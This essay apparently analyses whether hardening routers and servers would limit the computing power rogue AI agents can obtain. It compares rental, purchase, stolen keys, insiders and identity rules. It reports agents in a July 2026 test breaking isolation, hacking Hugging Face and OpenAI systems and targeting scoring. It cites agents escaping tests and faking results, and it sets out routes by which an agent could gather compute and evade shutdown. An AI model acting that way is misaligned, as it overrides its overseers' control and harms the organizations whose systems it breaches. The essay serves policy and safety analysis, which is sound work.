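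Buterin acknowledges that verified software has failed before. In November 2025, a researcher reported that a partly verified cryptography library produced different keys on different computers from the same input. The bug was in a part that the proofs didn't cover. In other projects, developers forgot to specify an important property or made false assumptions about hardware. AI also makes it easy to write large amounts of new code, so the number of flaws could keep growing even as developers fix old ones.

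David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief who co-wrote its November findings, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable enough. This is compatible with Buterin's view because the two are describing different periods, but the difference matters if a dangerous agent arrives during the transition. Buterin proposed liability as a stopgap in case AI develops faster than good defenses.

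His argument also depends on fixes reaching the machines. Attackers can use a fix to find the same flaw in unsupported equipment, so finding and fixing flaws in maintained machines can give attackers more ways into abandoned ones.

### Which machines keep up

Machines that update automatically and have a well-funded maker should gain most from AI-aided defense, because one company can use AI to find a flaw, test the fix and send it to millions of customers. There is some evidence that this process has become faster. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

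Owners of well-run GPU servers can keep up with AI attackers, since they have technical staff and can use AI to look for exposed pages and old software. Owner liability would improve security most at companies that could keep up but don't. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can uncover. Fixes already exist for outdated PHP and open Ray pages, so the owner mainly has to pay somebody to apply them.

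Unsupported routers, cameras and TV boxes will probably fall further behind in security. AI might write a fix for an abandoned router, but many devices accept updates only from their maker, and most owners wouldn't know how to install the fix. Verified software will reach these homes only when people replace the equipment, which could take a decade or more. Until then, an internet provider can protect an unsupported router by blocking access to a flaw, but it will have to add blocks as AI finds more flaws.

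The fraction of compromises that hardening prevents (e in the formula) could stay high for years on a GPU server whose owner keeps installing fixes. On a router, that fraction starts to fall when support ends, and AI will probably make it fall faster. Hijacked compute may therefore become harder for an agent to get while home internet addresses remain plentiful.

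## Rented, stolen and inside access to computing power

An agent that finds fewer GPU servers to hijack can still rent GPUs, buy them, pay to use a model on someone else's servers, steal an account, or get access from inside a company. How easily it can do these things determines s in the formula, the share of its loss that it makes up in these ways. Hardening other people's machines has almost no effect on most of them. Stolen accounts are the main exception, because some of the passwords and keys are stolen from insecure computers.

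### Renting GPUs

In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour and for two H100s at $5 to $8. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rental transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, two H100s would cost $5.48 to $7.06 an hour, still within the May range, or about $48,000 to $62,000 a year.

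The largest cloud companies charge more. Amazon sells prepaid blocks of time at $5.97 per H100 per hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12, and some of the large clouds' eight-GPU servers are at the top of that range. Newer GPUs also cost more. In late November, the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

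Small providers and online marketplaces can be far cheaper. Some marketplaces let people rent out their own machines, including gaming PCs. In September, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, from 6 cents an hour. Its 24 GB of memory is enough for the compressed 27-billion-parameter model. On December 3, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* included a GPU for 50 cents an hour with 192 GB of memory, which could hold Palisade's 119 GB model by itself. These are the lowest prices on offer, and they can change quickly. According to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, the price of the cheapest A100 on the marketplace Vast.ai doubled within a week in November, to 53 cents an hour.

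Large numbers of GPUs are much harder to rent. The research firm SemiAnalysis helps companies find them, and short-term capacity had sold out by March, according to its report *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). When the firm looked for 64 H100s or similar GPUs, half the providers it asked had none. Prices for one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35.

A million agents might need 170,000 to 330,000 GPUs, which would cost $11 million to $22 million a day at October's transaction price. AI companies usually get clusters of that size through four- or five-year contracts. Cloud companies often borrow against these contracts, so their lenders have a reason to look closely at the customer.

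For small orders, a large cloud company typically asks for a payment card and a phone number, and it limits how many GPUs a new account can use until the customer requests more. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI agents can pass such checks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one task in which an agent signs up for Amazon's cloud, with simulated email and text-message verification. In another, the agent has to fool a simple identity check with a fabricated ID and a matching selfie. A real cloud company's fraud team may be harder to fool than these simulations. Air and colleagues cite the institute's finding that measured ability at self-replication rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, although no model tried to replicate spontaneously.

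A provider can shut down a rented server within minutes, but it may take much longer to decide to, because an agent running an AI model looks like any other customer running one. By then, the agent may also have spread to other providers. Palisade rented its four test machines from three small companies, Hyperstack, Spheron and JarvisLabs, so a shutdown by one of them would have left copies running at the others.

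Securing other people's routers and servers does not reduce the number of GPUs for rent. It might make renting them slightly harder for a rogue agent that would have paid with card numbers stolen from hijacked PCs.

### Buying GPUs

One H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July, not including a server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). At $2.74 an hour, the same money would rent one continuously for about 12 to 18 months. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, at $1,999 in January 2025, though shops have often charged more.

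A shop selling graphics cards needs a payment and perhaps a delivery address, but it rarely asks what a card is for. The physical steps are harder for a rogue agent, because somebody has to receive the card, install it, and supply electricity and an internet connection. A criminal who directs an agent can do all of this at home.

A rogue agent is hardest to cut off when it runs on purchased GPUs, because no provider can close the account and police have to find the machine and seize it. Hardening other people's equipment doesn't affect this kind of access.

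### Paying for a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers pay for the tokens they send and receive. An agent that uses a hosted model needs only a small machine for its control program, and it gets a much stronger model than it could run on a gaming card.

SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that its staff were paying an average of about $5 per million tokens. At that rate, 150,000 tokens would cost 75 cents. A rented A100 running a 27-billion-parameter model could produce the same number for 28 to 57 cents, so renting saves little on a small job. Heavy use of hosted models is expensive. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

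The average price per token for paid AI models dropped 39 percent from October to November 2026, while the number of tokens customers paid for rose 79 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average is weighted by use, so some of the drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models.

Opening an account with a model provider usually takes an email address and a payment card. Since 2025, OpenAI has also required a government ID from organizations that want to use some of its models through its API. Providers process every request, so they can look for signs of hacking more easily than companies that rent out GPUs. They can also block an account almost immediately. An agent that depends on one hosted model would then stop working, unless it could switch to an account with another provider.

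### Stolen accounts and model keys

Programs normally identify themselves to a hosted model with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. The security company Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" in 2024, after finding attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. Stolen cloud accounts can be even more useful to an attacker, because an established customer may already have permission to rent many GPUs.

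Thieves also sell the access they steal. In 2025, Microsoft identified members of a group that had collected exposed customer credentials, used them to enter AI services, and resold the access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that some of this autumn's AI-assisted attackers used illegally resold access to commercial models. Buyers don't have to pass the provider's identity check, because the account belongs to a real customer who already passed it.

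The owner or provider can cancel a stolen key in seconds, but only once somebody notices the theft. That might happen within minutes if the provider flags strange activity, or at the end of the month if the first sign is the bill. Until then, spending limits cap the loss. A careful thief could stay below them and use little enough to escape attention, but would then get little compute from each key.

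Hardening helps to the extent that thieves get keys from compromised machines. A company that patches its web server makes it harder for an intruder to read the keys stored there. But securing machines doesn't stop programmers from accidentally publishing keys in shared code, or employees from typing passwords into fake login pages.

Cloud customers already have a financial reason to protect their keys, since they receive the bill if the keys are stolen. When a home router is hijacked, by contrast, strangers suffer most of the harm. It is unclear how much Buterin's rule would add to the customer's incentive, because the agent takes over an account while the equipment belongs to the cloud company. A court might therefore not treat the customer as the owner of anything the agent took over.

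### Customer-identification rules

On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as Arnold & Porter (2024) explains. The department published a proposal on January 29, 2024. Like banks, American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify who their foreign customers are, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

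The proposal defines infrastructure broadly enough to include proxy services, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The rule could thus make it harder to buy home internet addresses as well as compute, at least from American sellers.

Cloud companies objected to parts of it. Their trade group, i2Coalition, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about the models they train. That would reduce paperwork for honest customers, but an agent or a criminal could make false statements.

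AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposed rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Providers would have a year to comply after the department published a final version, according to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*. Even a final rule published this month would therefore not take full effect until December 2027.

The rule would also leave gaps. An agent that used an American's stolen identity might pass as a domestic customer, and one that rented from an independent foreign provider would avoid the rule altogether. The rule also covers training more thoroughly than everyday use, but a rogue agent mainly needs GPUs to run an existing model.

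US export controls can stop a company from shipping an advanced GPU to China, but they generally don't stop it from renting the same GPU to a Chinese customer over the internet. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not yet voted on it on July 30, when the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

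The bill would not by itself make cloud companies identify their customers, because the department would first have to write detailed rules. Its sponsors mainly want to keep Chinese companies from using American chips, but the rules might lead cloud companies to check customers more carefully in general, which could also hinder a rogue agent. However, the bill defines remote access as access by a "foreign person", and an agent acting alone is not legally a person.

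The European Union does not appear to have a general duty for cloud companies to verify their customers. Its NIS2 Directive requires the companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 18, 2026, authorities in one member state can order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. This could speed up an investigation, but if the provider never checked its customer's name, the name it hands over may be false.

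### The dispute over denying paid compute

AI safety researchers disagree about whether such rules could keep paid compute away from rogue agents. Some think it would be fairly easy. They accept that an agent could probably make money through crime, but they expect it to have more trouble turning the money into GPUs, since it needs a seller and sellers can be regulated. They also expect an operation to become easier to detect as it grows, and a rogue agent to fall further behind legitimate AI companies, which would have far more compute.

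Others think it would be very hard to keep rogue agents from getting computing power. Huge numbers of GPUs are already spread around the world, and nobody tracks most of them. One participant in the debate reported renting three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. An agent could also pay people to rent or buy GPUs for it. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep looser ones to attract business. And if the agent's copies worked in hundreds of separate groups, police who found one group might not find the rest.

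The two sides are partly answering different questions. Those who consider denial hard mostly argue that the world could not reduce a rogue agent's compute to zero. They don't expect such agents to control even 5 percent of all GPUs, and they agree that governments could limit the scale. Those who consider denial easy focus more on whether an agent could compete with a major AI company.

A larger model would also need more servers. If a frontier model had 10 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, it would take up 10,000 GB of memory, while a server with eight H100s has 640 GB. The agent would need at least 16 such servers, and perhaps 20 to leave memory for its work. Renting 20 would cost about $440 an hour, or $3.8 million a year.

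The servers would also have to pass data to one another for every token. One researcher in the debate roughly estimated this at 32 kilobytes per token, so a connection carrying 1 gigabyte a second could handle up to about 30,000 tokens a second. The researcher thought this would probably be fast enough, though not obviously. If so, a frontier model could run on ordinary rented servers without the special networking of a large AI cluster.

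Current prices and shortages suggest that both sides are right at different scales. An agent could already run the models in Palisade's experiment on two rented GPUs, and no existing rule would reliably stop it from renting them. Getting twenty large servers would take a lot of money and probably convincing paperwork. Almost no one can get hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so identity checks on large orders could work well even if small orders stayed easy.

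### An employee who helps an agent

An employee of an AI company, a cloud provider or a university can give an agent access that no outsider could buy. The employee might share a login, approve a job that should not run, or copy a model's weights. A criminal group could bribe an employee to do this. A rogue agent might persuade one that it deserves help, or trick one into thinking its request came from a manager.

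There appears to be no public case of an employee knowingly giving a rogue agent computing power, but employees have misused their employers' computers for other reasons. In 2018, Russian authorities detained engineers at a nuclear weapons center in Sarov who had tried to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. Security staff noticed when the engineers connected the machine to the internet.

No one knows what an employee would charge to give a rogue AI agent access to their employer's computing power. The usual identity check would not stop the employee, who has already passed it, and neither would replacing routers elsewhere. The employer can withdraw access within minutes of discovering the arrangement. It can also make such help harder to give by requiring two people to approve large jobs or transfers of model weights.

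Owner liability might encourage internal controls if the law counted access granted by an employee as a takeover. Buterin's example of a takeover is hacking, and a court might treat an agent that an employee let in as authorized.

### Agents on their developer's machines

An agent already running inside an AI company can misbehave without first acquiring compute. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with such agents. On July 8, OpenAI started hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them had made contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of these later took part in the attack.

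OpenAI was supplying all of the agents' compute. If 1,200 agents worked at once and each GPU handled three to six of them, as in the Toronto experiment, they would need 200 to 400 GPUs. Renting that many H100s would cost about $550 to $1,100 an hour, and OpenAI's larger models probably needed more GPUs. A rogue agent outside the company would have struggled to find that many during the shortage earlier in the year.

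OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as the company acknowledged in a report on August 26. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or datasets (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). ISI Defense's advisory had described customer datasets as unaffected.

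Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for METR, found that the agents focused more on how it was scored. That investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so the public evidence about that compromise comes mostly from OpenAI.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint describes an intrusion that lasted about two and a half days and alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and monitored its experiments poorly. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem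 and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Other evidence supports OpenAI's point that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't show whether the company took enough care. METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehavior by agents from large AI companies, including escapes from tests, faked results and actions users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

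In principle, inside access is the easiest channel to close, because the developer owns the machines and can switch them off. Even so, the July attack lasted for days. Hardening by other companies could have helped only partly. Hugging Face could not have patched a vulnerability that nobody knew about, although stricter control of its credentials might have slowed the agents.

OpenAI owned some of the equipment that its agents took over. If they had gone on to cause a catastrophe, Buterin's owner liability rule could have made OpenAI liable as an owner as well as a developer. Hugging Face might also have been liable, even though it was a victim.

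### The channels compared

The prices below are from 2026 unless the table gives another year. The last column covers machines owned by people outside the channel, such as households with old routers.

| Channel | What it supplies | Price | Identity check | How fast it can be cut off | Effect of hardening other people's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs from large clouds | GPUs up to the account's limit | About $6–12 an hour per H100 | Card and phone; more for large orders | Minutes after the provider decides | Almost none |
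| GPUs from small providers and marketplaces | Usually one to a few dozen GPUs | About $2–4 an hour per H100; gaming cards from 6 cents | Varies; sometimes none | Minutes at each provider, but there are many | Almost none |
| Purchased GPUs | Compute with no landlord | $25,000–35,000 per H100; RTX 5090 $1,999 at launch in 2025 | Payment and perhaps a delivery address | Slowly; police must find the machine | None |
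| Paid hosted models | Use of a strong model, but not its weights | About $5 per million tokens for one heavy user | Email and card; government ID for some models | Almost immediately | Almost none |
| Stolen cloud accounts | GPUs up to the victim's limit | The victim pays | The victim has already passed it | Minutes after somebody notices | Some, if the password came from a compromised machine |
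| Stolen model keys | Use of a hosted model | The victim pays | The victim has already passed it | Seconds after somebody notices | Some, if the key came from a compromised machine |
| Help from an employee | Logins, GPUs or model weights | Unknown | The employee has already passed it | Minutes after the employer finds out | None |
| The developer's own machines | Compute the agent already uses | Nothing to the agent | None | Minutes in principle; the July attack lasted days | Little; it can protect outside targets |
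| Hijacked GPU servers, for comparison | GPUs and access to the owner's network | The cost of breaking in | None | After the owner notices | Large, if their owners do the hardening |

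## What attackers do when one supply is cut

An agent that loses one source of computing power will compare the others. How much the loss hinders it depends on the price of the next cheapest source, how many machines can still be hijacked, and what else the agent needs at the same time.

### The next cheapest channel

Suppose a hijacked GPU and a rented one are equally useful to an agent. It will then use whichever costs less:

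price the agent pays = min(price of hijacking, price of renting)

Hijacking also costs money, because the agent pays for the model time it uses to find a server and break in. It loses the server when the owner notices, so the hourly price is the cost of getting the server divided by the hours the agent keeps it. If a server with one GPU costs $48 to find and hijack, and the agent keeps it for ten days, the GPU costs $0.20 an hour. All the prices in this example are assumptions.

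With $10,000, the agent could get 50,000 GPU-hours by hijacking servers at $0.20 an hour. If owners secured every suitable server and the agent had to rent at $1.50 an hour, the same money would buy about 6,700 hours, 87 percent less. Better hardening couldn't reduce the hours further, because the agent would still rent at $1.50 even if hijacking became a hundred times more expensive, at $20 an hour.

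If hijacking machines already costs more than renting them, hardening against hijacking does not reduce the computing power rogue agents can get. This may be the case for small models, since the cheapest gaming cards rented for 6 cents an hour in September.

The cut is also smaller if the agent can't find enough servers to hijack. Suppose it finds only 5,000 GPU-hours at $0.20 each. It spends $1,000 on those and rents another 6,000 hours with the remaining $9,000. Hardening then reduces its total by 39 percent, from 11,000 hours to about 6,700. If the job takes only 5,000 hours, the agent can still finish it, but for $7,500 instead of $1,000.

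Some agents can't rent at the lowest price because they can't pass an identity check. Suppose providers that don't check identity charge $1.50 an hour, and the agent's alternative is to pay someone to rent GPUs for it at a total cost of $6 an hour.

| Channels closed | Cheapest channel left | GPU-hours for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hijacking, $0.20 | 50,000 |
| Renting without a check | Hijacking, $0.20 | 50,000 |
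| Hijacking | Renting without a check, $1.50 | 6,667 |
| Both | Renting through a helper, $6.00 | 1,667 |

In this example, identity checks achieve nothing while servers are easy to hijack, but they cut the agent's remaining hours by three quarters once owners have secured their servers. Hardening is therefore worth more when governments also regulate cloud companies.

### When machines are plentiful

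If an agent needs 10,000 routers and can take over 10 million, it runs short only after owners have secured more than 99.9 percent of the 10 million. Its search becomes harder much sooner. For example, the 10 million routers might be spread among a billion internet addresses, with the agent trying 10,000 addresses a second in random order.

| Share secured | Routers left | Addresses tried per router found | Time to find 10,000 | Cost at 1 cent per address |
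|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million | 100 | 2 minutes | $10,000 |
| 50% | 5 million | 200 | 3 minutes | $20,000 |
| 90% | 1 million | 1,000 | 17 minutes | $100,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 3 hours | $1 million |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 28 hours | $10 million |

If trying an address costs almost nothing, even the scenario in the last row delays the agent by only a day. If each attempt costs a cent, securing 90 percent of the routers adds $90,000 to the agent's costs, which might make it look elsewhere.

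Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* distinguishes "scalable" attacks from those that take effort for every target. Spam and worms are scalable because reaching twice as many people takes the attacker little extra effort. For non-scalable attacks, the attacker needs an easy way to pick out the targets worth attacking. Let d be the share of targets that are worth attacking and T the share of attacks that must succeed. When d is small, the attacker needs a sign that is about T/d times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest.

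If one attack in 20 has to pay off and one target in 10,000 is good, the sign an attacker uses to pick targets must be about 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. If hardening leaves only one good target in 100,000, the sign must be about 5,000 times as common. Signs that reliable are rare. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it. An attacker who insists on a very strong sign will also pass over many good targets that don't show it. Herley therefore expects a tenfold drop in the density of good targets to hurt the attacker more than tenfold.

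This is encouraging for hardening, but it applies poorly to routers. A router often reveals its model and software version when a scanner contacts it, which gives an attacker a reliable sign of whether to target it, with almost no effort. The argument fits GPU servers better, because an agent may have to break in before it learns whether a server has a suitable GPU. AI may weaken the argument there too, by reducing the effort needed to study each target. Herley also assumes that attackers want a profit. A rogue agent trying to survive a shutdown might spend far more on a server than the server would earn.

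### When an agent needs two things at once

Rented GPUs can replace hijacked ones, but they can't replace home internet addresses. An agent that needs both can only work as fast as the scarcer one allows:

working copies = min(GPUs × copies per GPU, addresses ÷ addresses per copy)

Suppose each GPU can run five copies of the agent, and each copy needs 100 home IP addresses to avoid being blocked. With 200 GPUs and 50,000 addresses, the agent has enough compute for 1,000 copies but enough addresses for only 500. Taking away half its addresses would cut the number of working copies to 250, while taking away half its GPUs would still leave enough compute to run all 500.

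Hardening routers and TV boxes could thus limit an agent that has plenty of compute but can't buy more addresses. If it can buy them, the effect depends on how much of its spending goes to addresses. For example, a copy that uses a fifth of a $1.50-an-hour GPU spends $0.30 an hour on compute. If it also spends $0.05 an hour on proxy traffic, doubling the price of proxies raises its total cost by only 14 percent. A shortage is more likely when the agent needs particular addresses, such as ones in a bank customer's town.

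### Weakest links and total effort

Economists have studied when one person's precautions are useless without everyone else's. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the example of a city's defenses to describe three cases:

- **Total effort:** a wall's strength depends on the combined work of all its builders.
- **Weakest link:** attackers can cross the wall at its lowest point, so only the least effort counts.
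- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

An agent that needs a single GPU server to survive a shutdown faces a weakest-link defense. A thousand careful universities can't stop it if another one leaves a suitable server open. An agent that needs ten thousand routers faces a defense closer to total effort, because its supply depends on what all the owners do. But if scanning takes almost no resources, the agent won't run short until only the worst 0.1 percent of routers are still open to it, so the least careful owners still decide the outcome.

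Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that large-scale attackers generally face a total-effort defense. This would explain why most internet users seem to go unharmed in a given year, despite many bad habits. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. As with Herley's other argument, the protection comes from the cost of dealing with each target.

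In Varian's model, each owner i chooses an effort x to maximize:

P × v_i − c_i × x_i

Each owner has a ratio of the value they place on the system staying secure to their cost per unit of effort. In the total-effort case, the owner with the highest ratio does all the work and the others do nothing. In the weakest-link case, the owner with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, since nobody gains by making more effort than that owner. A family with an old router has a very low ratio.

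The two cases also call for different liability rules. Varian finds that strict liability can work in the total-effort case if it falls on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, but that it generally fails in the weakest-link case. If one owner has to compensate another for any break-in, the second owner loses nothing and has no reason to take care, even though an intruder could enter through either machine. A negligence rule avoids this problem because anyone who falls below a set standard has to pay. Owners also know from the standard how much care to expect from each other.

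This only partly supports a law that protects owners who take specified precautions, because Varian's owners are also the victims, whereas a hijacked machine mostly harms strangers. Harm to strangers creates another difficulty for Buterin's rule. If an agent that fails to hijack one server takes over another, the careful owner avoids liability, the next owner becomes liable, and the victim is no better off. Owners would then be spending money partly to shift the problem to someone else.

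Varian also considers an active attacker, who gives up if effort costs the attacker more, relative to the possible gain, than it costs the defender. Cheap rental lowers that possible gain. At $1.50 an hour, ten days of GPU time are worth $360, so an agent that cares about price won't spend more than that to hijack one GPU for ten days. If the owner makes hijacking the server cost more than that, the agent will probably leave it alone and rent a GPU instead. Hardening can therefore protect the owner while barely slowing the agent down.

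### The IPIDEA takedown

The market for home internet addresses is a real-world test of whether attackers switch to another supply when one is cut. In October 2025, Spur told Krebs on Security (2025) that it had seen 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days. Three months later, Google began legal action against IPIDEA, one of the largest sellers, and took down many of the domains IPIDEA used to control devices and sell access to them.

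Lumen saw about 8.5 million devices a day connecting to IPIDEA's servers before the takedown and still saw about 5 million afterwards, a drop of roughly 40 percent, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. Lumen estimated that the true number before the takedown was 10 to 11 million.

Bitsight was counting exit nodes at 30 proxy services at the time, including five of IPIDEA's brands. By February 1, it could no longer see any of IPIDEA's nodes. Bitsight attributes this to its accounts running out of data. IPIDEA's websites were down, so customers couldn't buy more. When Bitsight regained access around February 25, it found 2.24 million exit nodes on the first day, compared with a peak of 2.8 million during the study.

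The infected devices had kept working in the meantime. On January 25, Bitsight found about 302,000 infections with Vo1d, malware that targets TV boxes, among IPIDEA's exit nodes. These were 55 percent of the Vo1d infections it could see worldwide, which implies a total of about 550,000. On February 15, while locked out of IPIDEA, Bitsight found at least 430,000 Vo1d infections among other services' exit nodes.

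Bitsight concludes that the botnet's operators redirected the devices to other proxy companies. Those companies may already have had access to many of the devices. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that about nine in ten of IPIDEA's addresses also appeared at supposedly competing providers. One address can serve several devices in a home, so the overlap in devices may be smaller, but a customer who switched companies could still often have ended up using the same TV box.

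Proxy companies can also switch suppliers. In December 2023, Bitsight led an operation against a botnet of more than 250,000 machines that supplied the proxy service ProxyAM. The following year, ProxyAM changed its name and began getting devices from other providers because its customers were leaving for competitors. Since the IPIDEA takedown, Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen other proxy operators that lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it.

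### NetNut and the price of home addresses

Many customers moved to NetNut after the IPIDEA takedown. Benjamin Brundage of Synthient told Krebs on Security (2026) that NetNut became much more popular afterwards, and that it was similar to IPIDEA in size, quality and price per gigabyte. The next cheapest channel therefore cost these customers almost no more than IPIDEA had.

On July 2, 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected to NetNut. Google disabled accounts that NetNut used to control devices, and used Android's built-in protection to disable apps containing NetNut's code. Google estimates that this removed millions of devices from NetNut's pool. NetNut's main commercial website stayed online for a time after the seizure, though experts said the servers controlling the botnet were down (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*).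 Shares in NetNut's parent company, Alarum, lost about 67 percent of their value within a week.

The NetNut takedown probably hurt customers more than it would have a year earlier, because many of them had just adopted NetNut as an alternative. Its supply also overlapped with IPIDEA's. NetNut's botnet, Popa, is an add-on to Vo1d, as Krebs on Security reported in June, and Vo1d had also supplied IPIDEA. But within five days of the takedown, a competitor called NexIP was advertising proxies to NetNut's customers from about $0.80 a gigabyte (*代理IP服务商NetNut因采用大规模不合规IP已被FBI查封，NexIP为你提供替代方案*, 2026).

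Nobody appears to have published a count of NetNut's exit nodes since July, but residential IP addresses stayed on sale. In August, ten providers were advertising rates that started at $0.49 a gigabyte, and the XCPE botnet of TV boxes ran until November.

The best price data come from Proxyway's *Proxy Market Research 2026* (2026), a trade survey that collected most of its data in March and April, between the two takedowns. Residential proxy prices had fallen by as much as 75 percent between 2023 and 2025, but the large providers had stopped cutting them by then. Decodo and Oxylabs replaced long-running discounts of 40 to 50 percent with permanent prices about 25 percent below the original ones, so their customers paid 25 to 50 percent more than before.

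The takedown was only one possible cause. AI companies were also buying huge amounts of proxy traffic to collect data, and Google had tightened its app store rules, which made new exit nodes harder to recruit. There was little sign of scarcity at the low end of the market, where services that relied on botnets often charged less than $0.50 a gigabyte and sometimes only $0.15. Google had shut down about a dozen of IPIDEA's brands, but more than a dozen similar Chinese brands were still selling.

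Takedowns are an imperfect guide to the effects of hardening, partly because they leave most devices infected. A family that throws away its TV box removes it from every proxy company's pool at once, so hardening should have a more lasting effect per device. But hardening would take years, giving proxy companies time to recruit other devices. It would also miss software that people install themselves, like much of what van Rijswijk-Deij found on university networks.

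### What happened when cars became harder to steal

Car theft is a better measure of how much crime moves when owners secure only some targets. An engine immobilizer keeps a car from starting without its key, so a thief can't simply hot-wire it. The European Union required one in all new cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

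van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, studied Dutch thefts of 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. They compared cars built before and after the device became standard, allowing for differences between models, ages and calendar years. The rule made this a fairly clean test, because whether a car had the device depended mainly on when it was built, whatever its risk of theft.

Cars with immobilizers had a 72 percent lower risk of theft than cars without them, partly because thieves turned to older cars, whose risk rose by 26 percent. The net reduction was 46 percent, so roughly a third of the apparent benefit came from moving thefts to other owners. These percentages are approximations from a logarithmic model, and an exact conversion gives 51, 30 and 37 percent. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40 percent. It estimates that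 preventing one theft took 34 immobilizers at €50 each, or €1,700.

The estimate of displacement is uncertain, and the increase for older cars could plausibly have been close to zero or about twice the estimate. Studies that don't measure displacement can exaggerate the benefit. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that thefts of American vehicles with immobilizers fell by 80 percent relative to similar vehicles without them. If some thieves switched to the unprotected vehicles, that would widen the gap without preventing any thefts.

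Some thieves instead took keys from showrooms, coats in restaurants and owners' homes, or hauled cars away on flatbed trucks. Only a minority seem to have done this, although the evidence is anecdotal. Motorcycle thefts kept falling, so van Ours and Vollaard saw no sign that many car thieves had switched to motorcycles. Thieves took about ten years to learn how to get around the device by reprogramming a car's electronics.

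The immobilizer reduced thefts by about 70 percent in the two cheapest classes of car but by only 16 percent in the most expensive class, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Police investigators thought it mainly deterred people who wanted a joyride or a way home after a night out. Professionals who stole cars to sell were more persistent.

### Why an AI agent may adapt more easily than a car thief

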